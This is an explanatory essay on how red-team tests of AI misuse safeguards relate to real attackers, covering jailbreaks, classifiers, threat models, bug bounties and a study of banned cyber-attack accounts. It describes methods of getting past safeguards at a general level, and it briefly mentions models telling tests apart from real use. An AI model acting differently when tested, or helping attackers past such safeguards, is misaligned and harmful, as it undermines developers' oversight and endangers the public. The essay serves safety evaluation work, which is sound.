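# From Red-Team Results to Real Adversaries: How Far Tests of AI Safeguards Generalise

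## What safeguards and red teams are, and what a test result can show

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their AI models on their own servers and let the public use them through a chat window or a programming interface. The models help with a great deal of ordinary work, but they could also help someone commit fraud, break into a computer network or, what concerns developers most, make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop or slow misuse. To find out whether the safeguards work, developers have people or automated systems try to defeat them and report the results. These testers are called a red team, a term that came to AI from military exercises and computer security.

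Developers use red-team results to argue that real attackers will fail too. Those attackers may have little in common with the testers. A red teamer usually works for a fee, for a limited number of hours, and within the law. Someone trying to build a weapon might have months and be willing to use stolen accounts, or might be a lone amateur who gives up after an afternoon.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

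*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes the protections that a typical large developer might use. The developer trains the model to turn down dangerous requests (refusal training) and adds classifiers, which are separate AI models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. An input classifier checks each request before it reaches the main model, and an output classifier reviews the request and reply together and can block the reply. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases is reported to the police. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to come back under another name. The developer also patches the safeguards. When it learns of a way past them from the internet, its logs or a cash reward scheme, it adds the method to the training data and updates the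 models, which in this example happens every 24 hours.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how the layers fit together in a real product, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology and passes them to a slower reasoning model, which decides whether the content is too dangerous to show. OpenAI measured each layer separately. On difficult prompts from red teamers with relevant doctorates, the main model alone gave a safe answer about 88% of the time. The fast classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set. These miss rates can be multiplied into a much smaller overall rate only if the layers fail independently, but an attacker is trying to make them fail on the same request.

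Bans and patches act more slowly. In a trial, OpenAI ran two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, which flagged every active red teamer for review, and staff banned the accounts. Patching can also cause a safeguard to block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes training a classifier on variations of the first half of about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming, then testing it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless questions wrongly blocked in one biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Developers could make their safeguards much stricter, but they would lose biologists as customers because more legitimate questions would be blocked.

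### How a red-team exercise runs

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, what resources they would have and what steps they would take. Experts use it to write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the answers from the safeguarded model, in any order and with any input they like. Graders compare each reply with that of the unsafeguarded model, which is the same model with its safeguards removed. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, a useless reply scores 0 and a reply as helpful as the unsafeguarded model's scores 1.

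Constant bans would interrupt the red teamers' work, so the same scheme leaves bans out of the main exercise. Instead, the developer tells red teamers when they would have lost an account and adds hours to their recorded time. A separate team that tries to get around the identity checks establishes how many hours to add.

Testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs or procedures that get a model to give help its developer wants it to withhold. For example, a model might refuse a question but answer it when the user presents it as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works on nearly any request in a domain with little extra effort, like a fixed opening paragraph that a user could paste before any question about chemical weapons. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because they expect a weapons project to need sustained help. Anthropic assumes such a project would need dozens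 of queries over weeks or months.

For its public challenge, Anthropic asked volunteers to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons and graded each answer against a list of expected details. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four got answers to all eight. These four took an estimated 50 hours on average, and at least 33 hours each. After getting seven answers, they needed at least three more hours to get the last, so their methods were "universal" only to a degree.

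The attack success rate is the share of attempts, requests or attackers that defeat a safeguard, and it depends heavily on which of these is counted. Four successful people out of 339 is a rate of about 1.2%, but the rate by question in the same test is 100%, because somebody answered every question. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that a success rate is an estimate of an underlying quantity, and that this quantity is undefined until someone specifies what counts as success, which harmful goals the attacks are drawn from and under what conditions the attacker works.

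Evasion cost is the time or money an attacker must spend to get a given number of harmful requests answered. In the challenge, it averaged about 50 hours for eight answers. This average covers only the four people who finished and excludes the hours spent by those who gave up.

None of these numbers measures uplift, the increase in a person's chance of succeeding at a harmful task that comes from using the model. If two novices in a hundred could complete a dangerous task with a search engine, and five in a hundred could with the model's help, the uplift is three percentage points. A red team can establish that the model answered, but it takes another kind of experiment to find out whether the answer would have made someone more likely to succeed.

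### From failed testers to failed attackers

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe how a red-team result could support a claim of safety. Roughly, if developers try to misuse their own model and cannot bring about a harmless stand-in for the real damage, an outsider will not be able to bring about the real damage. They call this argument naive and say it needs supplementing because a bad actor may put in much more effort. Developers usually draw a milder conclusion. Anthropic, for example, claims to have put significant obstacles in an attacker's way but does not claim to have made misuse impossible. The milder conclusion still depends on the same inference, which can fail in three ways: real attackers may differ from the testers, the deployed system may differ from the tested one, and getting an answer from the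 model may not lead to actual harm.

Test results depend partly on who does the testing. FAR.AI, an outside research group, spent 40 hours testing ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of defence but not all. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks over four rounds of testing and patching. A developer that had relied on FAR.AI alone would have had no universal attack to report. The comparison is rough, though, because the institute began on an older model with older safeguards. According to OpenAI, it could also read the safeguards' internal reasoning and the policy text behind them, which ordinary users cannot.

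Shah and colleagues recommend making up for attackers' extra effort by giving the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a deliberately weakened system. A red team can also be stronger than the attacker it represents. If a strong team fails to break the safeguards, that is more than enough evidence that a novice with little money would fail too. It is harder for a red team to imitate the number of people searching for jailbreaks. Once a model is public, that pool can be very large, and most of the people in it have no interest in weapons, but an attacker with no skill can use whatever they post.

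A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety if it would have failed against any system. Kaur (2026) formalises this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, where the weight of a clean result depends on how much more likely the test was to find harm in an unsafe system than in a safe one.

The system tested is often not the one released to the public. The classifiers in Anthropic's challenge were earlier versions. The production versions were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so Anthropic warns that they may be less robust than the challenge suggested. Anthropic did replay attacks from a previous round of testing against the version it was about to release. That version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. I don't find this very reassuring, because the attacks were not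 new.

They were not, because people had devised them against an early version, and someone facing the new one would devise others. The model may also behave differently under test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

An answered question can overstate or understate the risk of actual harm. Jailbroken answers tend to be worse than the unsafeguarded model's. On the sixth question of the challenge, they contained an average of 6.0 of the expected details, compared with 9.6 for the unsafeguarded model. However, the jailbroken answers did slightly better on the second question, and Anthropic points out that testers moved on as soon as they had a passing score. Even with a perfect answer, an attacker would still have to find materials and do laboratory work, so a broken safeguard may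 add little risk.

An unbroken safeguard may also prevent little harm. An attacker might piece together what they need from innocent-looking questions, or pursue a harm that the test requests don't cover. Anthropic's main analysis excluded threats that need only a short exchange with the model, because Anthropic thought them less likely. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population that a threat model describes and the population that actually gets the system. More testing on the same requests does not narrow this gap.

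### Why this began to matter in 2025

For several years, developers could ignore most of these difficulties because their models were not good enough to help anyone make a weapon, so a jailbreak caused little more than embarrassment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Shah and colleagues call a safety case that relies on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities an "inability" safety case. They contrast it with a "red teamed" safety case, in which the model does have a dangerous capability and the developer argues that the safeguards keep attackers from using it.

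In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model needed them, but said it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It then gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same precautionary rating.

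An inability argument rests on tests of the model without safeguards, so it depends little on how ingenious jailbreakers are. A developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability has to give up that argument, and its case for release then depends on safeguards holding against people it has never met. Anthropic's new protections were narrow by design. The company said that they did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work only on particular questions, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also predicted that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often.

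Shah and colleagues wrote that red teaming could measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needed more research.

### The UK institute's five steps

The closest thing to a standard procedure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which appeared in February 2025. It asks a developer to do five things:

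1. State what the safeguards must achieve. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent them from doing so. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions it is making.
2. Write down the safeguards plan. This covers system safeguards, which stop people who have access from getting harmful help; access safeguards, which keep attackers out altogether; and maintenance safeguards, which keep the defences effective over time.
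3. Collect evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, from red teaming, fixed sets of test prompts and automated attacks. Outside parties should gather some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can undo a result that was sound on the day of release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the reassessment plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements, and share the reasoning with outsiders for criticism.

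A developer that names the attackers at the outset knows whom its red team has to imitate. Reassessment helps with systems that change after testing. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which shows why reassessment is needed.

The procedure gives less help in judging how far getting a question answered would take someone towards causing actual harm. A developer can follow all five steps and still not know how many hours it should take to evade the safeguards. The AI Security Institute acknowledged this problem in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published in May 2025, and asked what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk. Clymer and colleagues attempt an answer in their example safety case, which estimates risk quantitatively.

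### Models that anyone can download

Most of this reasoning assumes that the developer controls users' access to the model. That is not true of an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make the model work, and anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer has no accounts to ban and cannot force a patch on people who already have the file. Users can retrain the model until it stops refusing, or delete the code that filters its answers. As Bengio and colleagues observe, nobody can recall the weights once they are out. Theft of a hosted model's weights would create much the same situation.

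Developers can give open-weight models some protection. Removing dangerous material from the training data leaves less for an attacker to recover, and researchers are working on models that resist retraining. But the developer's safety argument then rests largely on the model's lack of capability, and the developer has to show that the model would be of little help to an attacker even after someone had tampered with it. OpenAI took this approach with the open-weight models it released in August 2025, reporting that versions it had retrained for misuse still fell short of its threshold for high capability.

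Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on hosted models can achieve. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best hosted models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If the gap is similar for dangerous capabilities, an attacker who cannot get past a hosted model's safeguards may be able to get the same capabilities from an open-weight model within a year.

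## Deciding which attackers the safeguards must stop

Under the UK institute's procedure, a developer should specify which attackers its safeguards must stop before any testing starts. "Malicious users" is too vague, because the developer can't determine from it how long a red team should work, what the team should know about biology, or whether it should have stolen accounts. A usable threat model has to set out the attacker's resources and steps, the exact harm, and the points where an AI model could help.

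### From a harm to an attacker

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, sets out a complete threat model. The harm is mass killing with a known biological or chemical weapon. The attackers are individuals or small groups with modest resources, chosen because such people already occasionally attempt mass murder by other means. The AI model would give a novice the knowledge of an expert, well beyond what the public internet offers.

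Anthropic narrowed down the threats to consider by asking where a model would make the most difference. It left out radiological and nuclear weapons because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle than getting the knowledge. It prioritised biological weapons that could start a pandemic over chemical ones, reasoning that an attacker would probably need many separate chemical attacks to do comparable damage, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

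Which jailbreaks matter depends on the route an attacker would take. Anthropic focuses on universal jailbreaks, particularly those that don't make the model's answers worse, because it assumes that a non-expert would need sustained help. It admits that someone might instead get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without going back to the model, and it has less confidence in its safeguards against that person. A single excellent answer extracted by a red teamer therefore matters much more if one session is enough than if attackers need sustained help.

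Anthropic then lists eight ways the attacker might get sustained help, one of which it has redacted. It considers the most likely to be a universal jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. The attacker could also discover a private jailbreak, buy one on the black market, or abuse the access of a trusted customer whose account has no filters, for example by stealing the key that the customer's software uses to reach the model. Other possibilities are stealing the model's weights, using a copy that someone else stole, and combining the answers to harmless-looking questions. Several of these require money or a willingness to steal, but no skill at jailbreaking.

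### The resources of four kinds of attacker

| Resource | Lone novice | Criminal group | Expert-backed team | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Under $30,000 | Thousands to millions of dollars, if the crime pays | Millions of dollars | Few practical limits |
| Time | Weeks to months | As long as the work is profitable | Months to years | Years |
| Subject skill | Little or none | Good at fraud or hacking, poor at biology | People with recent doctorates | Its own specialists |
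| Jailbreaking skill | Copies what others post | Buys jailbreaks or employs someone who finds them | Learns or hires it | Large teams working on nothing else |
| Computing power | A home computer | Rented or hijacked servers | A rented cluster | National data centres |
| Accounts and credentials | A few accounts, mostly in their own name | Many fake or stolen accounts | Perhaps genuine research accounts | Stolen keys, insiders, possibly stolen weights |
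| Willingness to break the law | High for the attack, but may fear being caught early | Routine | High, with a strong need for secrecy | Its own law may not apply |
| Access to other models | Public chatbots and small open-weight models | Open-weight models with safeguards removed | Large open-weight models, retrained for the project | All of these, and perhaps its own |

Clymer and colleagues are the source for the novice's budget, and Anthropic is the source for the expert-backed team's money and doctorates. Anthropic's planning also includes the large state teams. The other entries are rough guesses, and a developer would have to replace them with evidence about the harm it is studying.

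These resources do not all increase together from left to right. A criminal group may have far more stolen accounts than a team of biologists but know nothing about biology. Account bans might therefore stop the biologists but barely slow the criminals. It is also risky to describe a red team simply as "stronger" than an attacker, because testers who are much better at jailbreaking than any novice may still have nobody who would buy a stolen key.

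### What developers mean by a novice

Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, which excludes anyone who asks a few alarming questions and loses interest.

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI asks whether the model gives such people meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Its novice could be a biology graduate, while Clymer and colleagues' novice might never have been in a laboratory. The graduate could get more out of an incomplete answer and ask narrower questions that look like ordinary research. Evidence that safeguards stop one would not show that they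 stop the other.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* refers to low- to medium-resourced actors, which could cover the first two columns of the table and part of the third. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk of computer attacks without specifying a particular attacker, so a red team could not work out a budget from that description alone. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers to entry for malicious actors and models that increase the damage attackers can do.

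Anthropic has two separate definitions for chemical and biological weapons, which it labels CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets them out as follows:

- **CB-1, known weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
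- **CB-2, novel weapons.** The model can stand in for scarce human expertise. With it, a well-resourced team could design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, when it would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic's example of such a team has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes.

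The attacker in CB-2 is already skilled and needs the model for one missing kind of expertise. Safeguards good enough for CB-1 may therefore be inadequate for CB-2. For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer with a CB-2 model be able to argue that even well-funded and well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Anthropic's plan for its own models is less demanding. The company promises protections at least as strong as those for CB-1, applied to more topics, and says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations.

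CB-2 has become more pressing because Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give CB-1 help. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic's assessment of that model therefore focuses on whether it can replace or speed up expert researchers. The reviewers want Anthropic to work with outside groups on new CB-2 tests.

The definition of the stronger attacker has also changed. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, according to its policy's change log. By February 2026 its description of moderately resourced attackers included expert-backed teams, and in May it revised the threshold again to follow the threat more closely. Such revisions can be sensible, but a red-team result for one definition does not automatically apply to the next, so the developer has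 to check whether the new attacker has anything the testers lacked.

Novices may also become more skilled over time. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use the case to challenge the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill thought to come only from doing the work. A motivated amateur may learn more in several months than a definition of "novice" based on education would suggest. Anthropic says that experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and that the company is unsure how skilled its attackers would be.

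### Jailbreaking skill and subject skill

One reason to worry less about jailbreaks is that the people who can find them may need the model least. Breaking good safeguards takes patience, technical ability and perhaps money, and someone with all of these might be able to build the weapon or write the malicious software without an AI model. The people who would gain most from the model's help would fail to get it. If this is right, safeguards can prevent most of the added harm even when a fair number of people get past them.

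Suppose that ten experts and ninety novices want to build a weapon, and that the model would raise each expert's chance of success from 20% to 21% and each novice's from zero to 3%. If five experts and no novices get past the safeguards, the model adds 0.05 expected successes (five times 0.01). Five novices would instead add 0.15 (five times 0.03), so the added risk depends on who gets through as well as how many.

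The argument depends on jailbreaking skill and subject skill going together. In hacking they plausibly do, since both involve probing software for weaknesses. There is less reason to expect this in biology, because someone can get good at tricking chatbots without learning anything about viruses, and vice versa.

Skilled people may also want the model's help. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessments, Claude Mythos Preview could provide information that saves even experts substantial time. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the people Anthropic has blocked include scientists. A team can be strong in one discipline and weak in another that its project requires, as CB-2 describes.

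The argument becomes much weaker when people can share or sell jailbreaks. Suppose one of the experts in the example above sells a jailbreak to thirty novices, who no longer have to break the safeguards themselves. The model then adds another 0.9 expected successes (thirty times 0.03), eighteen times as much as before, even though the safeguards are no easier to break.

Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to buy a jailbreak, because the seller would have to find buyers who would keep it secret, and the attacker would have to be one of them. A large purchase would also add to the attacker's risk of detection. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, which is more than the novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example has in total, so a seller who wanted only one buyer would do better to approach Anthropic. But a seller could offer the same jailbreak to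 several customers at a lower price, and some sellers will not want to deal with Anthropic. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer itself buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

A novice could use a publicly posted jailbreak for free. Anthropic says that many effective ones are widely known for models protected only by refusal training. For its own models with the newer classifiers, it reported in February 2026 that it had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025. Its contractors had not found any in private forums either, but Anthropic said it could not tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to reach the places where people trade them. Anthropic had also taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks that paid testers reported.

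AI systems can now do some of the searching for jailbreaks too. The UK institute's automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks was an early sign. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its reward scheme together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a comparison with reward schemes that ran from April to September. Anthropic built its system to help defend its models, which it knows better than an outsider could. Still, if software can match hundreds of experienced people, an attacker with money and computing power may not need to be good at jailbreaking. The argument from skill would then apply mainly to novices who cannot buy, copy or automate a jailbreak, and a developer would need evidence about how many such novices there are.

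### What 832 banned accounts reveal about skill

Most of this reasoning is about weapons that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has built with a chatbot's help. There is more evidence about computer crime, because people already use AI models for it and developers catch some of them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

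The researchers, who work at Anthropic, summarised what each account had done, then matched the activities to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of the methods that computer attackers use. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how far the model could contribute to the harm, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage.

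Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds (560) used it to develop malicious software, while only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and lateral movement was the strongest marker of high risk among the techniques. The share of accounts rated medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

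Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score, so a developer would have learned little about how dangerous an account was from how expert its owner seemed. After the researchers removed skill from the total to avoid counting it twice, its correlation with the remaining components was 0.28, which means differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

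Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration, which means building software around a model so that it can carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction, now separates high-risk from low-risk attackers better than technical skill does. Their main example is a state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic disrupted in 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The operators had connected Claude to existing security tools and let it choose and execute many of the steps, while people set the targets and directed the final extraction of data.

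The evidence that skill plays only a weak role is better than the evidence for the role of orchestration. Guru and colleagues could not count autonomous orchestration across the 832 accounts and correlate it with risk, as they did with skill, because the catalogue has no entries for it. Their conclusion about orchestration depends heavily on one striking case. The result for lateral movement is also less independent of the risk scores than it looks, because they say their scoring gives such activities the highest weights.

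Even the finding about skill needs some caution. Claude graded each person's skill from their prompts and use of tools, so an expert who delegates everything in short instructions might look like a beginner. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and only from people Anthropic had caught. If the most skilled attackers are the best at hiding, the sample would make skill look less important than it is.

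The study also has no comparison group. A high score shows that someone used Claude for dangerous work, but not how much worse they would have done without it, so the study can't settle whether skilled people gain less from a model. It does give developers a reason to add the software an attacker can build around a model to the list of resources, at least for computer crime.

### Realistic attackers and unlisted ones

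Researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) that much academic red teaming has had the wrong priorities. They want red teamers to base threat models on what real attackers might do, and to test products against clear safety specifications rather than abstract ethical principles. They also want tests of the whole deployed system, because a developer can detect and ban malicious users as well as train the model to refuse.

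Test results are more useful for making decisions when the test states the attacker's budget and purpose. The developer can then ask whether getting past the safeguards would take more resources than this attacker is likely to spend. If testers can do things that no attacker could, every safeguard may fail, and the developer will learn little about which one to use. It may respond by blocking more legitimate biology without making the system any safer. Almost any safeguard will pass if testers give up after an hour.

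However, a realistic threat model depends on someone correctly identifying the realistic attackers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August assessment, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) worries that choosing a few concrete threat models leads people to neglect the rest. He thinks the narrower CB-2 definition is a reasonable main scenario but dislikes looking only at AI models that replace scarce experts. He also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models.

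Mowshowitz argues that if a developer lists eight dangers and prepares for each, its success against those eight is poor evidence of how it would handle a ninth. The eight would be a fair sample only if the developer had not planned for them in advance. The argument is about AI systems that act against their developers' wishes, but it applies equally to human attackers. Even if a red team imitates the listed attackers well, its results are poor evidence of how the safeguards would handle attackers missing from the list.

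Clymer and colleagues' safety case at least makes the assumption explicit. For the calculations about novices to count, the developer must first defend the claim that its assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along the chosen route. If a criminal group might be able to use the assistant to cause the same harm, the developer would have to rule that out with other evidence or extend the analysis to cover it. The developer's claim may be harder to support than anything the red team measures, because it concerns all the attackers the developer has decided not to study.

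Anthropic has had trouble even with a kind of attacker that its February report included, people who abuse trusted access. The published version listed the main groups exempt from the filters: up to 10,000 users at a life sciences company, government users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. It did not mention the contractors who rate the model's answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those contractors' platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, and Anthropic later acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even CB-1 attackers. Red teaming the filters would not have exposed the problem, because a malicious contractor would not have had to get past them.

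## Recruiting and equipping a red team as strong as those attackers

After naming its attackers, a developer has to find testers who are at least as hard to stop. Clymer and colleagues make this a formal claim in their safety case, which requires individual red teamers to be more competent on average than individual novices, have competitive resources, and be well motivated to succeed. If the claim is true, a real novice should take longer to get past the safeguards than the testers did. The test is then conservative, meaning that it errs by overestimating the risk.

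If the red team is weaker than the attackers, the results may not reveal it, because a weak red team and a strong safeguard both produce a long record of failed attacks. The developer therefore has to show separately that its testers are good enough. The team needs some outstanding testers as well as a good average, because among enough novice attackers, a few will be better than a typical contractor.

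### Who to hire

In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for each flaw they report, to bring in people who will try different approaches. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than their peers to keep people motivated, but this could also remove someone whose unusual approach takes a long time to work.

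Contractors chosen for their jailbreaking skill may know little biology. In comments to the US AI Safety Institute, CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, recommended putting subject experts on red teams and teaching red teams the common ways around safeguards. Anthropic has mostly kept subject experts and jailbreakers separate. Staff from the consultancy Deloitte who had biosecurity experience spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4, with and without its safeguards, to judge how much it could help with a known weapon. Other people, recruited for their jailbreaking skill, attack the classifiers.

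Separate teams of biologists and jailbreakers can miss attacks that need both skills. A biologist may know an innocent-sounding question whose answer contains the same information as a forbidden one, while a jailbreaker would keep trying to disguise the forbidden question. If every successful attack changes only how a request is presented, not what it asks for, the team probably lacks subject knowledge.

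The clearest sign that a red team is incompetent is that someone else succeeds where it failed. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a developer's own testers had missed these, that would have been better evidence of weak testers than of strong safeguards. The developer could assess its testers sooner by giving them an older model with known weaknesses and counting how many they find.

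### What the testers know

Testers need at least as much information about the safeguards as attackers will have. A developer that plans to publish a description of its defences on release day has to show it to the red team beforehand. Clymer and colleagues also give testers whatever a novice could use, including other AI models, research papers, hired online workers and a cash budget. Testers can split a request into parts and assemble the answer from several conversations.

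Unlike attackers, testers usually have someone to tell them whether an answer is right. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge, people needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to pass the sixth question. An attacker might discover that an answer is wrong only after weeks of failed laboratory work.

Clymer and colleagues compare three ways to handle this:

- **Testers do not know the answer and pay a heavy penalty for each wrong submission.** This is closest to an attacker's position.
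- **Testers do not know the answer but can submit freely, up to once every five minutes.** The example safety case uses this version.
- **Testers know the answer in advance and have to make the model produce it.** This is the easiest task and so the most conservative test, provided the developer stops people from pasting in the answer and asking the model to repeat it.

A realistic red-team exercise is hard to sustain because testers who face the same questions month after month learn the answers. If the developer replaces the dangerous questions with harmless stand-ins, testers may also be able to look the answers up.

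### Time and pay

If Anthropic had stopped everyone in the 2025 challenge after 30 hours, it would have recorded no universal jailbreaks, because all four people who succeeded needed longer. A developer should suspect that a test was too short if people were still making progress when it ended. Clymer and colleagues set no fixed end. They keep the red team working after release, and some members search for months because a novice's attempt could last that long.

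Few people will work for months without good pay. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, contractors receive a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk their attacks reveal, while bounty participants earn money only when they get requests answered. Neither group should own shares in the developer, because a successful attack might delay a profitable release.

The bonus also has to depend on how testers get their answers. If they earn money for every answer regardless of method, they will use clumsy methods that would quickly get an attacker's account banned. Clymer and colleagues therefore pay testers to avoid the monitoring as well as the refusals.

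It is harder to say how much money is enough. In May 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed about 50 hours. At its later maximum of $45,000, the rate would be $900 an hour. But these rates apply only to someone who is certain to succeed. If each participant works 50 hours and one in ten succeeds, the expected rate at the higher maximum is $90 an hour. A good security researcher may have better offers than that, whereas someone who wants to build a weapon isn't choosing work by its hourly rate.

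A prize for only the first success lowers the expected rate of pay further. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the main reward to $50,000 and replaced short campaigns with a continuing private programme, which at least gives people more time to earn a reward for their work.

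According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute consider which incentives are right to be an open research question. They also warned that a reward programme does not by itself make a model safer.

### Bans and patches during the test

When Clymer and colleagues replace bans with extra hours on a tester's record, those hours also reduce the tester's bonus, so testers still have a reason to avoid being caught.

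Patching needs a different adjustment, because daily updates can be too slow to affect a test. A tester who finds a jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, whereas an attacker might have a use for only a few answers that day, and the patch could arrive before he needs more. To make the test comparable, the developer patches the jailbreak after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first. The limit is three because the experts estimated that a novice could benefit from no more than three answers in a day.

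If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer will have few chances to see whether patching works. In that case, it can make several variations of one successful jailbreak and give them to different testers to see how long each keeps working.

### Choosing the requests

Experts should write requests for every stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need them. Clymer and colleagues keep the list from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise fit their defences to it. Some questions are too dangerous to give to testers, so the developer may use safer substitutes, but it then has to show that it trained the safeguards equally thoroughly on both. Where there are too many routes to cover, the developer can pick tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work, because an attacker who fails at those will probably fail at the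 others too.

A short list can make safeguards look better than they are because some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others, as Anthropic acknowledges. Suppose the safeguards work well on nine tenths of dangerous questions and badly on the other tenth. A developer who draws five questions at random has a 59% chance of getting none from the badly protected tenth. The chance falls to 43% with eight questions and about 1.5% with forty. A narrow list is worse than a short one, because adding questions on the same topic would not expose a weakness on other topics.

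A short list of questions can also make safeguards look worse or better, depending on the scoring rule. If testers have to get the model to answer every question to win, one unusually well-protected question can disqualify a jailbreak that works on almost all the others. The developer would then report that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though an attacker might not need that answer.

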